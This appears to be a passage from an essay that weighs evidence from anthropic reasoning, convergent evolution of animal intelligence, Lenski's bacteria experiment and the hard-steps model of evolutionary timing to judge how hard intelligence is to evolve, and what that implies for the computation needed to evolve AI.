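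The floor is real, but it applies only to the comparison with a success rate of 1 in 10^1000. A follower of SIA could still accept a rate of one in a billion. The floor also depends on some way of counting observers in an infinite universe. Averaging the two answers is only one way to handle doubt about the rules, and there is no proof that it is the right one.

A rate of one in a billion weakens the argument from problem difficulty less than it weakens the argument from evolutionary algorithms. Luck on that scale amounts to about 30 bits of information, which engineers with some understanding of the problem might well supply.

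To the extent that you still accept the self-sampling assumption (SSA), our existence alone gives you no reason to change your estimate of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Whether you should change it depends on parts of life's history that our existence did not guarantee, such as how often other animals became intelligent and how long each stage of evolution took.

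## What convergent evolution shows

Convergent evolution is the independent appearance of the same ability in separate lineages, as with flight in birds, bats and insects. Octopuses can learn to open jars, and their intelligence evolved separately from ours. People were bound to find intelligence among their own ancestors, but our existence did not depend on octopuses becoming intelligent. The selection effect therefore doesn't apply to octopuses, and their abilities are evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, even under the self-sampling assumption (SSA).

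### What bats are evidence of

In Shulman and Bostrom's echolocation example, finding echolocation in Earth's bats raises the odds that it is common on planets with observers like us from even to 100 to 1.

Echolocation in bats can count as evidence that the trait evolves easily because humans did not descend from bats. If human evolution had required echolocation, every planet with observers like us would have it, whether it evolves easily or not, so finding it on Earth would not be evidence either way. Shulman imagines a naive engineer who sees both sonar and intelligence on Earth and supposes that they are about equally difficult, but only the presence of sonar is evidence of how easily the trait evolves.

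The result applies only to planets that already have observers. If observers need something extremely rare, such as four billion years of stable climate, the existence of bats is no evidence of how rare it is. How someone chose the ability also matters, because a person who picks the most striking ability around will always pick one that exists. An Earth without bats would have had other remarkable animals to pick from. This objection is weaker for intelligence, because people would have wanted to know about it whatever animals they had found.

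Several independent cases are much better evidence than one. Suppose an ability appears outside the observers' own line either three times per planet on average or only once per hundred planets. If the appearances are random and independent, finding at least one favours the first hypothesis by about 95 to 1, and finding at least three favours it by about 3.5 million to 1. If the three cases have a common cause, though, they may be little better evidence than one. Much of the debate about animal intelligence is over whether the cases are independent.

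### Octopuses, crows and elephants

| Animal | Last common ancestor with humans | What the ancestor was like |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | at least 560 million years ago | a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system |
| Crows and ravens | 300 to 320 million years ago | a lizard-like animal |
| Elephants | about 100 million years ago | an early mammal |

The worm-like ancestor of octopuses also gave rise to earthworms and nematodes. Octopuses evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles have, and they can remember, communicate visually and solve puzzles. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) mentions octopuses that unscrewed jar lids, escaped from aquariums and carried shells as shields.

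In the best-known result for crows, a captive bird called Betty bent a straight piece of wire into a hook, without being trained to, and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. In 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that wild-caught crows of the same species also bend the twigs they use as tools, so Betty may have been adapting a habit rather than having a flash of insight. Wild crows also make tools from leaves, pass on local ways of using them, and deceive other birds to protect their stores of food, and ravens plan ahead. Onur Güntürkün, who studies brain structures at Ruhr University Bochum, told Quanta Magazine that a bird with a 10-gram brain does "pretty much the same" as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one.

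Researchers had two crows judge whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right while some of the dots moved at random. The birds were accurate and took about half as long as primates do, according to The Transmitter's *Crows have brains ‘in the fast lane’* (2026). A simple visual choice requires far less than general intelligence, but the result suggests that a small brain with a different layout can still perform well.

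Shulman and Bostrom cite a review arguing that elephants are comparable to the great apes because of their tool use, number sense, empathy and success with mirrors. The mirror evidence is thin. In the best-known test, published in 2006, one of three elephants touched a mark on its own head that it could see only in the mirror. Elephants are also the weakest case of convergence, since they inherited a mammalian brain from the ancestor they share with us, whereas the ancestor we share with octopuses had almost no brain. Elephants are therefore evidence only that evolution can repeat the path from an early mammal to something like an ape.

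### Did birds and mammals inherit the same circuits?

The last common ancestor of crows and people was presumably not very clever, so cleverness evolved separately in the two lines. But both lines might have inherited the neural circuits that cleverness depends on, in which case only part of the design had to evolve twice.

In mammals, reasoning depends heavily on the neocortex, an outer sheet of brain tissue with six layers of neurons. Birds instead have clusters of neurons, including a large region called the dorsal ventricular ridge. In 1969 the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten concluded that the wiring inside this ridge was so similar to that of the neocortex that both must come from a common ancestor. A few decades later, the anatomist Luis Puelles found that the two structures grow from different parts of the embryo, and concluded that they had evolved independently.

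Researchers tried to settle this with newer methods in three studies published in *Science* in February 2025. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, by Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, compares chickens, geckos and mice. In all three, one kind of neuron receives sensory information from a relay deeper in the brain, a second combines it, and a third sends the result out. The researchers injected chick embryos at different ages with a substance that labels newly formed cells, and found that the receiving neurons form first in the chicken's ridge. In a mouse, other neurons form before them, and the combining neurons form last. Geckos have one circuit that develops like a mammal's and another that develops like a bird's. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits evolved separately and came to resemble each other because they do similar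 work.

Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues at Heidelberg University catalogued the cell types in a chicken's brain in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*. They found that birds share most kinds of inhibitory neuron, which reduce activity, with mammals and reptiles. Most kinds of excitatory neuron, which pass signals on, have diverged, except in the hippocampus. The third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each kind of cell. It also found that inhibitory neurons were closely similar. Excitatory neurons varied, but some in birds had switches much like those in the deep layers of the mammalian neocortex.

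These results favour independent origins but do not establish them. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues assume that neurons inherited from a common ancestor will still come from the same part of the embryo. But Zaremba's team found that bird neurons from different parts of the embryo can mature into the same adult type, so embryonic origin is a less reliable guide than that assumption requires. Experts also disagree about how to interpret the studies. Maria Tosches of Columbia University thinks they support Puelles, while Güntürkün thinks they are closer to Karten. Work from 2026 has not settled the argument. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* emphasises how much the cell types of vertebrate forebrains have in common despite their different layouts. Bassi (2026), in *Crows Can Make Decisions Based on Visual Information at Lightning Speed*,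 reports that the study of crows and moving dots suggests birds and primates have similar circuits for decisions, but both sides expect similar circuits.

The developmental evidence also concerns sensory circuits in a chicken, a gecko and a mouse, none of which is known for making tools. *Conscious birds* describes layers and columns like those of the neocortex in birds, but only in sensory areas. Much less is known about the circuits that let a raven plan. So the dispute affects how much of the basis for their intelligence crows and people inherited from a common ancestor, but not the more basic point that abilities similar to an ape's evolved in a lineage that had been separate from ours for 300 million years.

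### How much doubt this removes

Intelligence could be hard to evolve in many particular ways, and the total probability that it is hard is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. Shulman and Bostrom argue that convergence should lower the total by ruling some of them out. Suppose that someone gives a 40 percent chance to intelligence being extremely hard, made up as follows:

- 10 percent that the hard part was getting as far as the worm-like ancestor
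- 15 percent that it was getting from there to animals like crows and octopuses
- 15 percent that it was getting from those animals to people

If several lineages independently completed the middle part of the path to intelligence, that possibility is nearly ruled out. The other possibilities keep their relative probabilities, so the chance that intelligence is extremely hard falls from 40 percent to 25/85, or about 29 percent. This reduction is real but modest compared with the enormous factors that SIA produces.

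### Designs that may not scale

The middle part counts as solved only if crows and octopuses evolved the same kind of intelligence as our ancestors. They may behave as cleverly as an early ape but use methods that cannot be extended to human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with chess programs, which beat people at chess but cannot easily be adapted to other tasks.

*Beyond scaling* (Wack, 2026) gives a reason to take this seriously. It sorts vertebrate intelligence into four levels (rodent, primate, human, and whale or dolphin) and proposes that each depends on a different arrangement for sending feedback through the brain. If so, a brain would have to reorganise, not just grow, to reach another level. This proposal is theoretical, and it also poses a problem for the objection. Our ancestors were once small mammals, presumably with brains at about the rodent level. If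 those brains could not scale up either, evolution must have changed their design on the way to us, and it might be able to change the design of a crow's brain too.

Crows also do many different things well, unlike a chess program. There are ordinary reasons why crows and octopuses never developed much bigger brains. Crows have to stay light to fly. Most octopuses live only a year or two and never meet their parents, so they have little time to benefit from learning and nobody to learn from. A programmer would not face these limits, so the fact that the animals' brains grew no larger is weak evidence that their designs could not be developed further.

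### What the common ancestor may have supplied

The worm-like ancestor already had neurons. Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems evolved only once on Earth, so they could have been arbitrarily hard to evolve even though every clever animal has them. The lucky feature could also be less visible. The eyes of humans, octopuses and flies all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and similar control genes such as PAX6, which the animals inherited from a common ancestor, even though the eyes are built so differently that they look like a perfect case of convergence. Intelligence may depend on a similar inherited feature that nobody has noticed. For birds and mammals, which diverged more recently, one candidate is the inhibitory neurons they share.

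One decent reply is that if the lucky invention was the neuron, engineers may not need to repeat it, since computer models already predict the behaviour of single neurons quite well, though they could still be missing something important. Another is that neurons may have evolved more than once. Leonid Moroz and some other biologists think that comb jellies, which are soft-bodied sea animals, evolved theirs independently, although others disagree.

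A hidden advantage in the ancestor is harder to rule out. Earthworms and nematodes would have inherited it too and they remained simple, so it was not sufficient for intelligence, but it could still have been necessary. Shulman gives this as one of three explanations for clever animals. Observers would always descend from an ancestor whose brain was unusually easy to extend, and so would the other animals around them. The other two explanations are that human-level intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, or that a hard step separates crows from people.

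### Why there is no second human-level species

No other living species has science or writing, so convergence provides no direct evidence about the final steps to human-level intelligence. Perhaps many lineages become fairly clever and then stop advancing. They could lack something in the brain, but they could also lack hands, a suitable voice or a social life in which knowledge builds up over generations. A limit in the brain would matter much more to an engineer than the others, because software does not need hands and people can give it the knowledge others have built up.

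Shulman and Bostrom argue that the last step to human-level intelligence could be easy even though only one living species has taken it, because the first species to do so tends to prevent a second. Our species has caused mass extinctions, taken over the niche of the dominant tool-user and outlasted all other human species. If this is typical, most civilisations will be alone on their planets, even where intelligence evolves easily.

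The reply is right about the period since humans appeared, but a second human-level species was unlikely to evolve in that time anyway. Our species is about 300,000 years old. Even if a new human-level species arose every ten million years on average, the chance of a second one within 300,000 years of the first would be only about 3 percent. Human dominance cannot explain why no species reached human-level intelligence earlier, during the hundreds of millions of years when there were animals with brains but no people.

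### One extinction, several clever lineages

One possible explanation for that delay would also make the cases less independent. Older measurements of fossil skulls suggest that brains hardly grew relative to bodies throughout the age of the dinosaurs, and began to grow soon after the mass extinction that ended it 66 million years ago. Perhaps life was stuck in an arrangement that did not favour intelligence, until a disaster ended it without killing everything that could become intelligent. Crows, elephants and people would then all have their brains because of the same lucky event. The three lineages would count as roughly one case, which would remove most of the factor of 3.5 million.

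The skull data are old and patchy, and soft-bodied octopuses leave few fossils that could show whether they followed the same pattern. An extinction is unlikely to have affected the sea floor in the same way as the land, so octopuses may well be a separate case.

As with meteor strikes, luck of this kind matters less to a programmer than to someone counting civilisations. A programmer who saw simulated evolution stop progressing could remove the dominant species and carry on, but would need to recognise that the population was stuck and have some idea of what to remove.

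### Lineweaver and Powell

The astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver thinks the whole case for convergence is an illusion. In *Paleontological Tests* (2008), he treats isolated landmasses as separate experiments. Life in Australia, New Zealand, Madagascar and South America evolved separately for tens of millions of years, and nothing like human intelligence appeared in any of them. He also distrusts graphs that show brain size rising towards humans, because you can look back from any species with an extreme feature and find a trend leading to it. A graph of nose length could show a similar rise towards elephants.

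In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), the philosopher of biology Russell Powell argues that complex minds are not historical accidents, though he grants that many features of animal bodies may be. Brains that combine information from the senses and use it to guide flexible behaviour evolved separately in vertebrates, in arthropods such as bees, and in octopuses and their relatives.

Lineweaver and Powell disagree less than it seems, because Lineweaver is asking about creatures that could build a radio telescope and Powell mostly about creatures that can perceive, learn and solve problems. Both could be right, and the remaining doubt would then be about whether the step from crow-level to human-level intelligence is hard. Premise 2 requires that this step, too, not be hard.

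The absence of human-level intelligence on Lineweaver's isolated continents is only moderately strong evidence that it was hard to evolve. Suppose five landmasses were isolated for 50 million years each, giving 250 million years of separate evolution. If human-level intelligence arose once every ten million years on a typical landmass, we would expect 25 cases, and the chance of finding none would be about one in 70 billion. If it arose once every 500 million years, we would expect half a case, and the chance of finding none would be about 61 percent. The continents therefore rule out a very high rate, but they are consistent with a rate compatible with premise 2. Some of them were also small, which makes the absence of human-level intelligence there even less surprising.

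### Twelve flasks of bacteria

All of this evidence comes from Earth, where we have no record of how many lineages could have become intelligent and didn't. In Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*, by contrast, we can count the failures. In 1988 he started twelve populations from almost identical bacteria and gave them the same daily supply of glucose. The liquid they grew in also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. Any population that evolved the ability to use it would have a large new source of energy.

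For more than 30,000 generations, none of the twelve *E. coli* populations could grow on citrate, although each had undergone billions of mutations. By generation 31,500, one population could. In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population of Escherichia coli* (2008), Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Richard Lenski considered two explanations. The bacteria might have had one extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or earlier mutations in that population might have made an ordinary one useful.

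The researchers had frozen samples throughout the experiment, so they could go back and run evolution again from different points:

| Starting point | Cells tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The original ancestor | 8.4 × 10^12 | no citrate users |
| 60 samples from the first 15,000 generations | 9 × 10^12 | no citrate users |
| Later samples | | citrate use evolved again several times |

Bacteria from later in that population's history were significantly more likely to evolve the ability to use citrate. At least one preparatory mutation must have occurred by about generation 20,000, long before anyone could have seen its effect. The worm-like ancestor might also have had a hidden advantage of this kind. An observer who lived in the successful flask and sampled only recent generations would see citrate use evolve repeatedly, without knowing that eleven other flasks had failed.

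Later work made the ability look less mysterious. *E. coli* already has a gene for taking in citrate, but normally uses it only without oxygen. In the successful population, an accidental duplication put a copy of the gene next to a switch that turns it on when oxygen is present. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich bred *E. coli* under conditions that favored citrate use much more directly. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using strains, some after as few as 12 generations.

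An ability that appeared in one flask out of twelve after 30,000 generations became routine when researchers changed what they selected the bacteria for. Someone who wants to evolve intelligence could hope to improve on nature in a similar way, as Avida's programmers did by rewarding the simpler functions. But Van Hofwegen and colleagues knew which ability they wanted, and the bacteria already had the gene for it.

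## What the timing of evolution on Earth shows

For evolutionary steps that only our own ancestors took, we have no convergence to study and little evidence except the dates. The Sun is slowly brightening and will make the Earth too hot for complex life in roughly another billion years. Human-level intelligence took about 4.4 billion of the 5.5 billion years available since the Earth became habitable. Our existence guarantees that intelligence evolved before the Earth became too hot, but not how long before, so even someone who accepts SSA can learn something from the date.

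### Carter's coincidence

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter compared how long the Earth stays habitable with how long evolution would typically take to produce observers like us on a planet that stayed habitable forever. The first depends on the Sun's supply of hydrogen and the second on biology, and Carter saw no connection between them. For all anyone knew, evolution's typical time could be a million years or 10^50 years, so it would be quite a coincidence if it were close to the lifetime of a star.

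As Shulman and Bostrom set out the argument, this leaves two serious possibilities. The typical time for intelligence to evolve could be much shorter or much longer than the time a planet stays habitable. If it were much shorter, say 100 million years, with the same chance of success in every year, the probability that intelligence had still not evolved after 4.4 billion years would be e^−44, or less than one in 10^19. If it were much longer, intelligence would not evolve on nearly all planets. On the few where it did, it would have to evolve while the planet was habitable, so a date four fifths of the way through that period is unremarkable. Carter concluded that the typical time is much longer than the Sun's lifetime, and that intelligence almost never evolves.

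How much this should change someone's view depends on the range of typical times for intelligence to evolve that they took seriously beforehand. Suppose they spread their belief evenly over the orders of magnitude from a million to 10^20 years. Once the timing rules out everything below a billion years, 11 orders of magnitude remain, ten of them above ten billion years, so they should be about 91 percent confident that intelligence is rare. If their range had stopped at 10^12 years, the figure would be 67 percent. If they had a good biological reason to stop at ten billion years, they could not reach Carter's conclusion at all. The date at which we evolved is about half as likely if the typical time is three billion years as it is if the typical time is enormous, so the date counts only slightly against three billion years.

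### Picking locks against the clock

Carter supposed that the improbability came from a small number of hard steps, transitions whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet's habitable life. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) quotes his two original candidates, "the original establishment of the genetic code" and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development".

Robin Hanson explained the consequences in 1998 with a story about locks. Someone has to open five locks by trying combinations at random, without remembering which ones have failed. The locks have from one to five dials with ten numbers each, so on average they take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open. Each person who tries has one hour, and you hear only about those who succeed. In one successful attempt, the times were 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two shortest times probably belong to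 the two easiest locks. The other three are nearly the same, although the average times for those locks range from 1 to 100 hours. Shulman and Bostrom add that a lock with an expected time of a million years would still take only about 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful attempts.

This happens because a very hard step has almost the same tiny chance of occurring in every minute available. If its expected time is a, its chance in a short interval dt is about dt/a, whether the interval comes early or late. The probability density for n hard steps to happen at a particular set of times, in the right order, is therefore close to

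1 / (a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

The times themselves don't appear in this formula. So every ordered set of dates before the deadline T is equally likely, and the difficulties affect only how rarely anyone succeeds. Given success, the dates behave like n darts thrown at random at a line of length T and numbered from left to right. Two results follow:

- **Equal gaps.** The darts cut the line into n + 1 pieces, whose average length is T/(n + 1). Each hard step takes that long on average, however hard it is, and the same amount of time is left over after the last one.
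- **Late finishes.** Each dart has a chance of t/T of landing before time t, so the chance that all the steps have finished by then is (t/T)^n.

In Hanson's story, the two easy locks use about 0.11 hours. The remaining 0.89 hours split into four pieces of about 0.22 hours, three for the harder locks and one for the time left at the end. (The lock that takes an hour on average only just counts as hard.)

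Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) point out in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that medical researchers have used the same model for cancer since 1953. A human cancer typically requires six or seven mutations in one cell, each of which would take far longer than a lifetime to appear in any particular cell. But a body has about 3 × 10^13 cells, and around 40 percent of people develop cancer. The timing of these cancers follows the power law that the model predicts, which supports the mathematics but doesn't show that the model applies to planets.

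### How many hard steps, and where they could be

With 4.4 billion years used out of 5.5 billion, t/T is 0.8:

| Hard steps | Average gap | Chance of finishing as early as we did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 billion years | 80% |
| 3 | 1.4 billion years | 51% |
| 7 | 690 million years | 21% |
| 12 | 420 million years | 7% |
| 100 | 54 million years | 2 in 10 billion |

Carter at first allowed only one or two hard steps, because he expected the Earth to stay habitable for about as long again as it already had. Later climate models put the remaining time at about a billion years, so Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) raised the number to five, or six if life began on Mars. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) cites other estimates, from a best fit of four steps to a range that extends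 up to 12. Hanson and colleagues show that such estimates are imprecise. They get 3.9 steps if they use the 1.1 billion years that remain as the typical gap, and 12.5 if they use the 0.4 billion years before life appeared. A difference this large is expected, because each estimate rests on a single random gap.

Still, the model rules out hundreds of hard steps. Our ancestors could have had a few enormous strokes of luck, but between those events evolution must have proceeded at roughly its normal pace. If that is right, a selection effect cannot have sped up the whole evolution of brains through a long series of lucky accidents.

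The model also limits how many hard steps could have happened recently. Suppose there were seven hard steps, and the last one produced human intelligence just now. The other six fall at random over the preceding 4.4 billion years, so the expected number of them in the 6 million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees is 6 × 6/4,400, or about 0.008. Shulman and Bostrom infer that this period contained at most one hard step.

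Ege Erdil went further and suggested that the change from ape to human was too quick to be a hard step at all. This depends on when the wait began. If only an animal much like an ape could take the step, the wait began about 6 million years ago, and the step could have taken up to another 1.1 billion years. A hard step would finish that quickly in only about 0.5 percent of successful histories. But if any of several clever lineages could have taken the step over the past few hundred million years, its recent date is unsurprising, because people can only ask the question once the last step is complete.

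Much of this is encouraging for AI developers, who don't need to reproduce the genetic code, photosynthesis or the cell nucleus, all popular candidates for hard steps. Neurons appeared some 600 million years ago. On the same assumptions, the expected number of other hard steps since then is about 0.8, with a 41 percent chance that there were none. So the timing leaves room for perhaps one or two hard steps in the evolution of brains, at most one of them after apes appeared. But the timing limits only the number of hard steps, not how improbable each one was, because a single step with odds of 1 in 10^1000 would produce the same pattern of dates as one with odds of 1 in 100.

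### Giving one planet more time

The earlier correction for failed planets multiplied the computation by 1/p, where p is the chance that a run succeeds, because each failure meant starting again from nothing. Erdil used the hard-steps model to work out the price of letting one run continue instead. While p is small, it grows as T^n, so giving a planet k times as long multiplies its chance by k^n. Bringing that chance close to 1 takes about

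k = (1/p)^(1/n)

Erdil took p to be 10^−20, which makes k equal to 10^(20/n). The table applies this formula to Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP. Its last column assumes ten orders of magnitude less compute and chips a thousand times more efficient than the H100.

| Hard steps | Extra time | FLOP before savings | World electricity production after savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 times | 10^61 | about 10^16 years |
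| 2 | 10^10 times | 10^51 | about a million years |
| 5 | 10,000 times | 10^45 | about a year |
| 10 | 100 times | 10^43 | about 3 days |

If a chance of 10^−20 is split across ten steps, the problem becomes almost manageable, because the run keeps the steps it has already completed. Erdil thought ten was about the right number.

The formula works only if the steps are about equally hard. Ten equal steps with a combined chance of 10^−20 would take about 220 planetary lifetimes to complete on average, which is close enough to the 100 in the table. If nine of them instead had expected times of only three planetary lifetimes each, the tenth would have to take about a billion lifetimes on average to give the same combined chance. Both histories would leave the same pattern of dates, since the dates of hard steps don't depend on their difficulty. Nobody can therefore tell from the fossil record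 which row of the table to use, or whether any row applies.

The correction also treats time on one planet as interchangeable with computation. A simulated Sun need not age, so a program could run for a hundred planetary lifetimes with a hundred times the computation. But the generations have to follow one another, and even a billion years was too long to simulate in sequence. A larger population might replace some of the extra time, provided that each step becomes more likely in proportion to the number of animals and that all of them can build on a success. The starting figures also don't match. Cotra's 10^41 FLOP covers only the period since neurons evolved, so n and p should cover only the hard steps in that period. If there were only one or two, the correction helps little.

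### Disasters and dead ends

The hard-steps model assumes that a completed step stays completed, but an asteroid could wipe out every species that had completed it. Intelligent life would then evolve only if the remaining steps followed before the next disaster, so where it did evolve, these steps would be closer together than the model predicts. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* describes this effect. There could therefore be more hard steps than usually estimated.

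Suppose that disasters capable of undoing a certain evolutionary step occur every 100 million years on average. The chance of avoiding one for 700 million years is only about 0.1 percent, so the step probably happened fairly recently. The chance that it happened in the 6 million years before humans appeared would be about 6 percent, compared with roughly 0.1 percent without disasters. Two hard steps since the human and chimpanzee lineages split would still be unlikely, unless the disasters came every few million years and spared apes each time. Shulman and Bostrom think the effect is modest at plausible disaster rates, because a longer gap between disasters also gives the remaining hard steps more time to happen.

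They describe a more awkward case in a footnote. Perhaps nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but only a rare design can develop into a human brain, and whichever design comes first takes over the available niches. Intelligence would then never evolve on planets that started with the wrong design. On the few with the right one, it would evolve at the usual speed, so the fossil record would show no unusual dates. Hanson and colleagues call such a step "try-once" because it succeeds or fails immediately and allows no recovery. More time does not help with it, so Erdil's correction does not apply. A programmer could restart the search with a different nervous system, but each restart would take more computation, and the programmer would have to recognise when a design could not develop further.

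### Estimating the rates

Most researchers who study hard steps assume that the steps are hard and try to estimate how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead fixed the list of steps and used the dates to estimate each step's expected time. Their fullest version has four steps: the origin of life, cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction, and intelligence. Before looking at the dates, they allowed each expected time to be anything from a few minutes (about how fast bacteria can divide) to 10^19 years, with equal weight on every order of magnitude. They then calculated how well each combination of expected times fits the record, and corrected for the selection effect by dividing by the chance that all the steps finish before the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

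The table shows the probability assigned to each of two claims about the chance that a planet like Earth completes all the steps in time, before and after accounting for the dates.

| Steps in the model | Chance above 1%: before | After | Chance above 1 in 10^12: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 66% | 25% |
| Life, cells with a nucleus, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% | 51% | 5.9% |
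| All four | 18% | 0.03% | 39% | 1.4% |

The dates do affect the result, because long gaps fit badly with fast steps. But even before any data were included, the four-step model put an 82 percent probability on a chance below 1 percent. And once the expected times are much longer than the life of the planet, making them longer still does not worsen the fit, so how tiny the final chances are depends on the arbitrary upper limit of 10^19 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate that, with four steps, the upper limit would have to fall to about 63 billion years before a chance above 1 percent received even 10 percent probability.

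They consider such a low limit unreasonable because some transitions may need a rare combination of many parts. For example, a protein chain of 300 units has more than 10^285 possible shapes, far too many to search at random. Yet real proteins fold within seconds because, according to the same passage, evolution has favoured sequences with an easy downhill route to the right shape. We cannot tell from dates whether the fitness landscape offered a comparable route to intelligence.

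These figures have limited implications for AI because they cover every step from a lifeless planet to people, and a programmer could skip three of the four. The figures also depend on the assumption that our existence alone is no evidence. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried SIA instead, it ruled out the extremely slow rates entirely, but they set that result aside because SIA has so many strange implications elsewhere.

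A related dispute is whether life starts easily, as many people infer from its appearance within a few hundred million years of the Earth becoming habitable. If later steps in evolution are slow, only planets where life began early have time to produce observers, so the early date may be "a selection effect, not a rate measurement" (*Earth as a Closed Life-Support System*, 2026). Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, found that estimates of how easily life starts depend mainly on the choice of prior, and that the early date is consistent with life being arbitrarily rare.

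Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, tried to reduce this dependence by comparing fast and slow scenarios directly. The analysis gave odds of at least 3 to 1 that life starts quickly, but only 3 to 2 that intelligence rarely follows. In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025), Kipping raised the odds of a quick start to 9 to 1 or 13 to 1, depending on which evidence for the earliest life one accepts. The result about intelligence is the relevant one here, since software does not need the chemistry of early life. Odds of 3 to 2 give little reason to change one's mind about premise 2. They are also far from the near-certainty of the four-step model, which depends largely on how many steps the model includes and the range it allows for each.

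### Stars that outlast the Sun

If the chance of success grows as T^n, it is hard to explain why we appeared so early. About three quarters of stars are red dwarfs, which are small and dim and last about a trillion years. If their planets stay habitable that long, they have roughly 200 times as long as the Earth. With six hard steps, each such planet would be about 6 × 10^13 times likelier than the Earth to produce intelligence eventually. Nearly all civilisations should then arise around red dwarfs in the distant future.

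Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 percent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. To explain why humanity appeared so early, they propose that some civilisations expand very fast and take over everything they reach. These civilisations would fill the universe within a few billion years, after which no new ones could evolve, so any civilisation that evolves independently must do so early. Hanson and colleagues estimate that such civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume.

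Erdil's figure of 10^−20 comes from this work and a rough count of the planets in the space that one expanding civilisation would have to itself. It may be much too low as the success rate for intelligence, because it leaves out civilisations that never expand. The model also has three adjustable numbers fitted to three observations: the number of hard steps in Earth's history, the date of our appearance, and the absence of visible aliens. For now, that leaves little other evidence to check the model against.

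Snyder-Beattie and colleagues prefer to conclude that something makes planets around red dwarfs at least 10,000 times less suitable for intelligence than Earth. The cause might be flares from the star, or the fact that one side of such a planet can end up always facing the star. Hanson and colleagues object that such explanations assume advanced life can only develop much as it did on Earth. A third response is to doubt the assumption of hard steps, which created the puzzle.

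### Waiting for oxygen

Carter found it "hard to think of any particular reason" for a long delay before humans appeared. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, reply that people who study the Earth's history can easily think of one. For about the first 52 percent of that history, the air contained almost no oxygen. Oxygen reached stable, near-modern levels only 400 to 420 million years ago, after 91 percent of the planet's history had passed. Humans need at least half of today's oxygen level to live in a place permanently, and an open fire needs about 88 percent of it. On this account, humans appeared late because the Earth could not support them earlier, and there may have been no hard steps.

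Mills and colleagues also question the usual reason for calling a step hard, that it happened only once. Some steps may have happened several times, with only one lineage surviving. The ancestors of plants acquired their light-gathering bodies by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this was unique until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants, and if they had died out we would probably never have heard of them. In other cases the first success may have prevented a second by filling the niche or changing the planet. For instance, the oxygen that early bacteria released destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

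Carter's coincidence weakens if the window for humans opened 400 million years ago and will close in 1.1 billion years, because we then arrived only 27 percent of the way through it. A typical time of a few hundred million years would fit that arrival. The chance of finishing that early is 27 percent with one hard step inside the window, 7 percent with two and 2 percent with three, so large numbers of recent hard steps look even less likely than before.

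Carter considered the oxygen objection in 2007. He agreed that if outside causes had delayed the oxygen, the estimate would fall back to one or two steps. But he thought that living things had caused the delay, because oxygen builds up only when organisms produce it and bury enough carbon. The rise of oxygen could then be a hard step, or the result of one. Mills and colleagues answer that, in some models, oxygen reaches modern levels given enough time once photosynthesis exists. They grant that if the rise of oxygen was instead a matter of luck, a version of the hard-steps model survives, with geological steps in place of biological ones. They don't claim to have refuted Carter.

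Even if a lack of oxygen explains the delay, it does not follow that intelligence evolves easily. The wait for a suitable atmosphere would explain why intelligence did not evolve sooner, but not how it evolved. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of their model in which the last two transitions could not begin until there was enough oxygen, and it still gave a probability of more than 60 percent that the chance of intelligence evolving is below one in 10^12. That figure, too, depends heavily on the prior. The oxygen explanation removes Carter's reason for thinking that intelligence is rare, so someone who relies on SSA returns to whatever they believed before considering the timing.

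A programmer would benefit more directly if evolution was held up for billions of years until the air changed. Those years would not have been part of the search, so a simulation could skip them by starting with the conditions it needs. Estimates that begin with the first neurons already leave out most of this delay.

Telescopes may eventually test part of this. Mills and colleagues predict that if there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres and signs of technology will both be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Finding many oxygen-rich atmospheres would suggest that photosynthesis and the changes it brought were not flukes. Only signs of technology would be evidence about the step from animals to people, which matters most for AI.

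## What in artificial intelligence corresponds to evolution

If telescopes found signs of technology around many stars, premise 2 would look safe, but a programmer would still need premise 3, the claim that anything non-hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers.

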